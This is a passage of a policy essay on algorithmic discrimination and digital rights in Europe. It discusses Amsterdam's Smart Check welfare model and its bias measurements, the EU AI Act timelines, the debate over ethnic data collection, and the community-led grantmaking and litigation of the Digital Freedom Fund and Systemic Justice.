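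It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The city dropped several variables, including age, in response to the council's comments, but the members opposed the whole idea. In March 2022 they called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued anyway, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. But their distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which benefit recipients rejected AI in welfare decisions, and offering a right to appeal barely changed their minds. People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients would trust it.

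To test for bias, the city first had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
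| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated foreign nationals worse on the first three measures and Dutch nationals worse on the fourth. Judging by the figures, reviewers considered about 60% of applications from foreign nationals worth investigating, compared with 47% of those from Dutch nationals. When groups differ like this, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The data cannot show whether foreign nationals made more mistakes or whether investigators judged them more harshly. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

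By that measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. In response, the city reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to faulty applications from non-Western nationals and more to their sound ones, and did the opposite for Western nationals. On the test data, the gap almost disappeared. But gaps on other measures grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents, which the city had not checked.

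The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for flagging too low, which would have been easy to correct, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

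De Koning wanted another year or so to improve the model. But the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

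The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a conscientious government can make such a system fair by following the recommended steps. Hans de Zwart, a former director of the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, warned the city beforehand that correcting for migration background could leave migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes, no better off. The experiment also shows that consultation can mean little when the people consulted have no power to refuse.

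But Smart Check does not test Jansen Reventlow's stronger claim, that some systems do harm even when they work, because it never worked well. The final bias also did not follow the pattern she would predict. The city tested for bias by nationality, so it counted a Dutch citizen of Surinamese descent as Dutch, and the results do not show how racialised Dutch citizens fared.

Supporters of measurement can also point out that the city ran the same bias test on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. When the city dropped the model, it went back to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own bias. His criticism seems fair, because rejecting an algorithm leaves people no better off unless the city also changes how staff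 choose whom to investigate. Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council would have preferred the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lag behind living costs. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. This would use much the same technology to help poor people, and it fits the 2020 keynote's remark that the interesting question about smart cities is how AI could help fix inequalities. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, also wants governments to address the causes of discrimination rather than optimise a system afterwards, but she finds it difficult to say whether they should stop using algorithms for fraud detection altogether.

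### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, takes both approaches. It bans some uses of AI and allows others if companies and public bodies meet certain standards.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices. Several come close to what Jansen Reventlow wanted to rule out, including social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and real-time face recognition by police in public places. But the crime-prediction ban covers only assessments based entirely on profiling or personality traits, and the face-recognition ban has exceptions, such as finding missing people.

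Most of the systems in this dispute fall into the "high-risk" category instead. Credit scoring is one of the Commission's examples, and a model like Smart Check would very probably qualify too. Developers of high-risk systems will have to use suitably representative training data and check it for biases that could lead to discrimination. In 2021, Jansen Reventlow objected to this part of the draft because it treated discrimination largely as a defect in the data. She quoted EDRi's view that no risk assessment is sophisticated enough "to undo centuries of systemic racism". That is true, but undoing racism is a very high standard for a product law, and checking the data could still prevent some harm.

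Much of the Act already applies, including its rules on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and its duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for uses such as credit and welfare will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that only one of the technical standards was ready by October.

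Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties on data have not changed. The European AI & Society Fund's *EAISF Funders Briefing on EU Deregulation* (2026) argued before the final vote that the Omnibus reversed protections against high-risk AI. But the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU merely gave itself more time. Nobody will know before the end of 2027 whether the data rules make lending or welfare systems noticeably fairer.

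### Whether Europe needs more data about race

Anyone who tests a system for racial discrimination needs to know the race of the people in it, but most European governments do not collect that information. Campaigners disagree about whether governments should. Jansen Reventlow is sceptical, as the title of her op-ed "Data collection is not the solution for Europe's racism problem" indicates.

In *Justice Denied*, Bernard Rorke (2022) of the European Roma Rights Centre, which brings court cases for Roma people, quotes two of Jansen Reventlow's arguments. The first is that people can misuse data collected "with the best of intentions", especially in a crisis, when the powerful look for someone to blame. The second is that evidence does not produce change by itself. She argues that the United States has plenty of data on police killings of Black people but has lacked the political will to act.

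Rorke accepts both points and adds evidence for them. A former Slovak interior minister, Robert Kaliňák, openly called for statistics on "Roma crimes" so that the state could target Roma directly. Many of the Roma the Centre interviewed were uneasy about ethnic data, particularly where they had little trust in the government. Two years after the murder of George Floyd, American police were still killing Black people at three times the rate at which they killed white people.

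Rorke still wants the data. European officials routinely deny that their police and courts are racist, and figures make the denial harder to sustain. The Centre also knows from 25 years of litigation that data helps win cases. Data matters most in cases of indirect discrimination, where a lawyer has to show that an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Rorke's reply is persuasive because the American example shows only that data is not enough, not that campaigners would do as well without it.

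The European Network Against Racism's *Equality data* also calls for more data collection. It says that every EU country already gathers substitutes such as citizenship or country of birth, often without proper safeguards, and that these are too imprecise to measure discrimination. Amsterdam's nationality figures had the same weakness. The network says EU and national laws allow the collection of ethnic data if people provide it voluntarily and the collector respects data protection rules. It wants people to choose their own category and the groups concerned to take part throughout. According to its figures, more than 65% of people from ethnic minorities would give the information anonymously if it could help fight discrimination. Social Platform's *European Network Against Racism* says collection need not cost much, since governments could add categories to existing censuses.

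The network recognizes the dangers. In Quartz's *The 20 countries that don't collect racial and ethnic census data*, its researcher Ojeaku Nwabuzo recalls how European regimes used records of people's identities to persecute them. A report co-published by the network, and presented in an article on the website about:intel, warns that data-driven policing may entrench racial profiling. One can consistently want anonymous statistics about how institutions treat people and oppose police databases about individuals. But governments would have to keep the two separate, and Jansen Reventlow has good reason to doubt that all of them would.

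Communities can reduce the risk by collecting the data themselves. In Germany, the community organisation Each One Teach One set up the Afrozensus to document the experiences of the country's more than one million people of African descent. But Equinet notes that a lack of resources makes such projects difficult and rare.

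## Reorganising digital rights work around affected communities

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check but could not stop it. Jansen Reventlow sees a similar weakness in how organisations usually try to become more diverse, which is to bring in new people but leave the same people in charge. In the October 2020 keynote, she called "diversity and inclusion" a euphemism. She thought it led organisations to treat their make-up as a pipeline problem that they could solve by finding more candidates from certain groups. In her view, this produced token representation, and the field had to change its power structures instead.

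Suppose a privacy organisation hires a Roma lawyer after its director, board and funders have decided to spend three years on data retention. The lawyer will work on data retention. Under the change Jansen Reventlow wants, Roma groups would help decide what the organisation works on and control some of the money. Her reason was partly practical. The field is supposed to watch over everyone's rights, and she thought it had too many blind spots to do that while its members were so unrepresentative of society.

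### The decolonising process

The Digital Freedom Fund and EDRi started in March 2020 by talking to people they did not usually see at digital rights meetings. By October they had spoken to more than 30 individuals and organisations about their dealings with the digital rights field and what a decolonised field might achieve. They also spoke to digital rights organisations and funders, which brought the total to over 50 conversations by December.

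That month, 30 people from justice groups, digital rights organisations and philanthropy met online. *Envisioning a Decolonised Digital Rights Field* (Jansen Reventlow and Fernandez, 2020) describes how they imagined the news headlines of 2040, when visitors to a "Silicon Valley Mausoleum" would struggle to believe that a few technology companies had once held so much power. The participants then discussed what a programme of change would need and what might hinder it.

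*Creating Conditions for a Decolonised Digital Rights Field* (Meyer and Chander, 2021) reports that many people at the Fund's 2021 strategy meeting saw a gap between the field's priorities and the daily problems of marginalised groups. For many communities, the main digital rights issue was getting a device, or the electricity to run it. Grassroots groups also found it hard to work with established organisations that had more power and used a different vocabulary, so they often missed out on joint funding bids.

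The design phase ran from June 2021 to December 2022. Thirty participants from about 24 organisations formed working groups on subjects such as funding and partnerships. Laurence Meyer of the Fund and Sarah Chander, by then at EDRi, wrote up the results as a draft programme, Meyer and Chander (2023), in *Decolonising the Digital Rights Field in Europe*. The main proposals were:

- an annual summer school at which racial, social and economic justice organisations would set the agenda for digital rights work and write a manifesto
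- a "Learning and Design Lab" in which funders, grant recipients and community experts would redesign how funders take applications and share out money
- "movement doulas", paid organisers with experience in social justice who would connect those movements with digital rights groups
- a coalition of technologists who would offer their skills to grassroots groups
- research into the colonial roots of the field's funding, with recommendations for how funders could make reparations

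The participants also listed signs that power had shifted, such as shared decision-making, collective control over where money goes, and pay for the emotional and care work that marginalised staff have to do as part of reform. They set no targets and left a fuller set of indicators for later, which makes it hard to tell whether the programme is succeeding, even by its own standards.

The draft acknowledged that the Fund and EDRi might not be the right organisations to lead the work in the long run, given their power in the field. After a public consultation, they presented a final version in Brussels in October 2023. In 2024 the Fund set up Weaving Liberation to carry it out. The new body has its own leadership and staff and, since 2025, separate accounts, but it uses the Fund's administration.

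Weaving Liberation now makes its own grants. STGM's *Digital Justice Fund 2026* describes a call for applications to support collectives led by marginalised groups. Weaving Liberation's funding comes partly from large foundations. Ford Foundation's *Core support to Weaving Liberation* records $200,000 for two years from March 2025, and Luminate's *Digital Freedom Fund (DFF)* records $400,000 in 2025 for the grant programme. Aspiration's *Policy Leadership Initiative* credits the process that led to Weaving Liberation as an inspiration for a programme to broaden participation in digital policy. But that process took about four years from the first conversations to a new organisation, and there is little public evidence yet of what that organisation has changed for people outside the field.

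### What the Digital Freedom Fund changed

The Fund's internal changes are easier to check. In *Decolonising the Field, Decolonising Ourselves* (2021), its founder, Jansen Reventlow, asked whether the Fund was fit to support the kind of field she wanted and answered "probably not". It had built its methods in 2017 around existing organisations.

Most of the changes came after Jansen Reventlow left Digital Freedom Fund. The Fund's *Annual Report 2024* describes a new structure, adopted in June 2024, that spreads decisions across the staff, and a salary formula based on the cost of living and each person's responsibilities. The board still holds all formal authority. Staff said they liked the new arrangement, but a year later the Fund still saw a need for clearer decision-making.

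The change to grants matters more for other organisations. Previously, two outside experts reviewed each application and the Fund decided. *Transforming our grantmaking through participatory decision-making* (Vink, 2024) announced a pilot in which a paid "peer group" would decide instead, at first only on research grants, about a fifth of the funding. The Fund chose ten members from around 40 applicants. They reviewed 22 applications in early 2025 and approved three. The Fund then expanded the group to 17 and let it decide on every type of grant. The larger group approved 13 of 73 applications. The board made the system permanent in March 2026.

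In *One year of community-led grant decision making* (Avramov, Luong and colleagues, 2026), members openly discussed the difficulties of the process. It took far more time than an ordinary review. Some members wanted to favour small local organisations, while others preferred projects with a clear route to wider impact. Jill Toh pointed out that the number of applications raised the question of who has the time and knowledge to write a "good" one. A peer group that judges written proposals can easily end up rewarding the same professional skills as the experts it replaced.

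In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Digital Freedom Fund reported a record 132 applications. Of its 24 grants, 15 went to organisations it had never funded before, though another passage in the report counts 26 projects. Recipients included the Black Sex Worker Collective in Berlin, for work on platforms that remove sex workers' accounts, and the European Roma Rights Centre, for work on Roma in Albania and Bulgaria who cannot access public services that have moved online.

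It is unclear how much of this is due to the peer group. Thirteen organisations received their first grant in 2024, before the group had decided anything, and the Fund had already begun to support a wider range of cases. In November 2023, for example, a Slovak court ruled in a case the Fund had funded that the state had discriminated against a Romani girl when schools moved online during the pandemic. The share of applications from newcomers fell from 57% in 2023 to 46% in 2024, then rose to 52% in 2025.

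The co-directors write that change "happens faster" when communities hold power, but they offer no comparison to support this. One success they list is a Spanish court's order against three executives linked to the spyware company NSO Group. The order dates from February 2025, before the peer group had approved anything.

The Fund has so far handed over only the final choice of grants, while the definition of participatory grantmaking that Vink quotes also gives communities control over strategy and criteria. The Fund describes the peer group as representing "the wider digital rights community", which is different from the communities that the technology affects. Many of the group's members are lawyers, researchers and activists, though some have personal experience of the harms at issue.

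### Letting communities direct the case

Jansen Reventlow went further when she founded Systemic Justice. The organisation's *Our history* traces the idea to 2019, when people online were celebrating a successful case that the Digital Freedom Fund had supported. A community organisation that had prepared the ground for the case over decades received little more than a brief mention, and Jansen Reventlow asked whose case it was.

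In a 2023 keynote for the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, Jansen Reventlow criticised what she called a "law first" approach. She described a well-known litigator who visited a group resisting police violence against Black youth, looking for a "perfect plaintiff" for a case the group had not requested. The police watched the neighbourhood so closely that the lawyer was unlikely to find a young person with a spotless record, and the lawyer had not considered what suing the police might mean for that person. Jansen Reventlow had also seen a proposal at the Fund to challenge an immigration law, and the proposal did not mention migrants. When the Fund asked why, the applicants said they would develop the legal strategy first and talk to possible plaintiffs later.

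Her alternative reverses the order. Systemic Justice's *Strategic plan, 2022-2026* sets out three questions for a new partner:

1. What larger change does the community want?
2. Does it want to use the courts to help bring that change about, and is it prepared to?
3. What shorter steps would lead there, and could any of them become legal action?

If both sides agree to go ahead, they hold five or six workshops to identify the issues, possible targets and allies. The community decides on the direction, and the lawyers handle the legal work. A group worried about pollution would begin with "ending environmental racism when it comes to clean air", and might conclude that suing the government over its climate plan is a poor way to achieve that. It might also bring a weak case for the publicity, an option Jansen Reventlow suggested early in her time at the Fund. She now cites the defeats that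 strengthened the campaigns for same-sex marriage and desegregation before they won.

### What communities asked for

Systemic Justice used a consultation to decide its first areas of work. In 2022 its researchers mapped more than 1,000 organisations, held about 100 individual conversations and ran an online survey that nearly 100 people answered. They also brought together 83 activists and organisers from 33 countries for six roundtables, then let participants challenge the draft conclusions. Williams, Kuntsman and colleagues published the findings that September in *Surfacing Systemic (In)justices*.

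The researchers found that the issues communities considered most urgent often did not reach the courts. Participants described people seeking asylum who could not get basic support, Roma and Traveller families living without clean water, and relatives of people killed by police who were still waiting for justice years later. Systemic Justice chose climate justice and social protection because participants considered them urgent and because few existing cases dealt with how different kinds of disadvantage combine.

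The consultation is good evidence of what these activists wanted, but weaker evidence of how common each problem is. The participants were not a random sample, and Systemic Justice says that its methods aim "to corroborate and validate" communities' accounts rather than question them. This approach may encourage people who have had bad experiences with researchers to speak freely. A lawyer preparing a case would still have to test their accounts, because the other side will challenge them.

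Technology came up within the six themes, but digital rights was not a theme of its own. A follow-up consultation in 2024 focused on technology. After 40 interviews in 19 countries, Systemic Justice reported that governments were using AI and other technology to reinforce the exclusion of marginalised people. This fits Jansen Reventlow's view that technology is part of older injustices. The findings also suggest that if affected communities set the agenda, some of the field's resources would go to cases with no digital element.

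### The Danish housing case

Systemic Justice's most prominent campaign is one of these. Denmark's "Ghetto Package" puts housing areas on a list based partly on their proportion of "non-Western" residents. Areas that stay on the list for more than four years must drastically reduce their not-for-profit family housing, through measures such as demolition and private development. Thousands of people have lost their homes, according to Systemic Justice's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

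Residents of Mjølnerparken, a Copenhagen estate, sued the housing ministry in May 2020. On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that central parts of the law may amount to racial discrimination, leaving the final decision to the Danish courts. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *European Court Reaffirms Principles of EU Law* (2025) said the judgment made a breach of the EU's Race Equality Directive likely.

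The case shows that residents can take a government to Europe's highest court on a question of race and get a favourable ruling. The residents sued before Systemic Justice existed, with support from the Open Society Justice Initiative, so the case is not a clean test of Systemic Justice's model. Susheela Math, who led the Initiative's work on the case, joined Systemic Justice only in 2025. Systemic Justice helped the residents prepare for the judgment and organised a press conference in their community centre. It has also worked with the housing movement Almen Modstand on a wider legal strategy designed by residents.

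Systemic Justice's own cases have moved slowly. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the organisation expected a feminist collective to file a first case in 2025 over beauty products marketed to Black women that studies have linked to cancer and other illnesses. In its next annual report, it said the collaboration had continued but did not mention a filing. Systemic Justice says that community-led work can move only as fast as trust develops. That is a reasonable explanation, but after four years there was still no court result to judge the approach by. The organisation planned an external evaluation for 2026.

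### Redress and existing law

Jansen Reventlow also wants courts to offer people more than money. In the Public Law Project keynote she suggested apologies, commemoration, the return of land, access to health services and support for community projects. She accepted that many legal systems do not allow these remedies, but thought lawyers should ask for them anyway because courts will not change otherwise. Some victims, such as the Dutch parents who had to repay years of childcare benefit, would still have had good reason to want their money back before anything else.

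Jansen Reventlow's position on the law has shifted somewhat. In 2020 she called for enforcing existing human rights law and complained that people who want new regulation forget the standards they already have. By 2023 she was describing the legal system as serving people with power and warning that a legal win is not the same as justice. The two views are compatible if the law is a flawed tool that is still worth using, which is roughly how Systemic Justice treats it. But someone who thinks the courts are part of the problem needs a reason to spend scarce money on them, and the strongest reason would be a record of cases that improved people's lives.

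### Specialists and universal rights

One possible objection is that the field could lose expertise. The coalition that defeated SyRI won on privacy grounds, whereas a neighbourhood group that insisted on a ruling about racism might have lost. Jansen Reventlow would reply that her model keeps the lawyers and changes only who directs them, and that losing a case can be useful.

Letting the affected community decide whether to bring a case works when only that community takes the risk, but a bad precedent also binds people who had no say. Jansen Reventlow tells lawyers to consider those people's interests, but does not explain who should decide when a community wants to go ahead despite the risk to others. A specialist organisation that follows many cases across Europe is probably better placed to see that risk than a single local group.

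Privacy attracts broad support because almost everyone has something to lose, including people who would never join an anti-racist movement. The 2023 draft programme drew on anticapitalist and abolitionist thought, which could put off some of these supporters. The Fund responds that it always aimed for a field that protects "the digital rights of all". Cases that start with a racialised group can also benefit many others. In July 2024, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that ING Bank had discriminated against customers by ethnicity. The bank's automated checks had flagged people with "non-Dutch-sounding" names as potential terrorists, and the bank had frozen their accounts. The Fund says the ruling applies to every Dutch financial institution that uses similar screening. Campaigners can therefore choose cases by who is suffering most and still defend them as protecting everyone's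 rights, although some supporters may leave if the whole field adopts a more radical programme.

### Time, and who speaks for a community

Participation also takes time that small groups may not have. Activists told Systemic Justice that constantly dealing with emergencies was wearing them down, and participants in the decolonising process raised its emotional toll as early as 2021. The Fund pays its peer reviewers, and the team behind the 2023 consultation offered to pay contributors. Even when paid, a group run by volunteers may have nobody free to attend six workshops. Just over one in ten of the groups in the 2024 mapping used the law, and some of the others may have sensibly decided that their time was better spent on other work.

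Deciding who speaks for a community is harder. In Jansen Reventlow's example of a ban on head coverings, several activists told her that lawyers should have presented the ban as racism as well as a violation of religious freedom. Other women affected by the ban might care most about their religion, and both groups could fairly claim to speak from experience. The three questions for new partners do not help much here, because they depend on the community already agreeing on what it wants.

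People inside these projects recognise the difficulty. In *Community-led decision making* (Ćurčić, Domínguez de Olazábal and colleagues, 2025), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal asked who gets to take part in the peer group and whether it might repeat the exclusions it was meant to end. Systemic Justice gave its staff *Elite Capture* by the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a book about how power becomes concentrated within progressive movements. A more direct safeguard would be to publish how partners are chosen and what happens when community members disagree.

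### Is "decolonising" the right word?

Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang made the best-known objection to this vocabulary in a 2012 essay, "Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor". They argued that decolonisation means giving Indigenous people back their land and their way of life. When people use the word for other kinds of social reform, they can feel absolved of colonialism without giving up anything they gained from it. Tuck and Yang were writing about settler societies such as the United States, but their point applies to anyone who borrows the term, including European campaign groups.

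Meyer and Chander list the essay among the influences on their draft and say that decolonising must include material reparations to the communities and lands that colonial powers exploited. Few of their proposals would provide reparations. The closest is the research on funders' colonial roots, which would end in recommendations. The Fund defined a decolonising process more loosely, as one that acknowledges the colonial roots of present-day oppression and challenges the structures that maintain it. Most of this is still metaphor by Tuck and Yang's standard. That is a good reason to choose a plainer name, such as sharing power, but it is not an argument against summer schools or peer review of grants.

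In her 2020 keynote, Jansen Reventlow warned that "decoloniality" could become a buzzword that people use without practising it. She also found it ironic that funders and the media had become interested only after the Black Lives Matter protests caught white people's attention during a lockdown.

Systemic Justice tries to guard against this by barring funders from dictating which issues or partners it takes on, and by aiming to get no more than 30% of its income from any single source. It accepts that philanthropy needs to change but says the work is too urgent to wait for ideal funding. In 2025 nearly all of its €1.37 million in income came from philanthropic grants, so it still depended on foundations for the money to bring cases.
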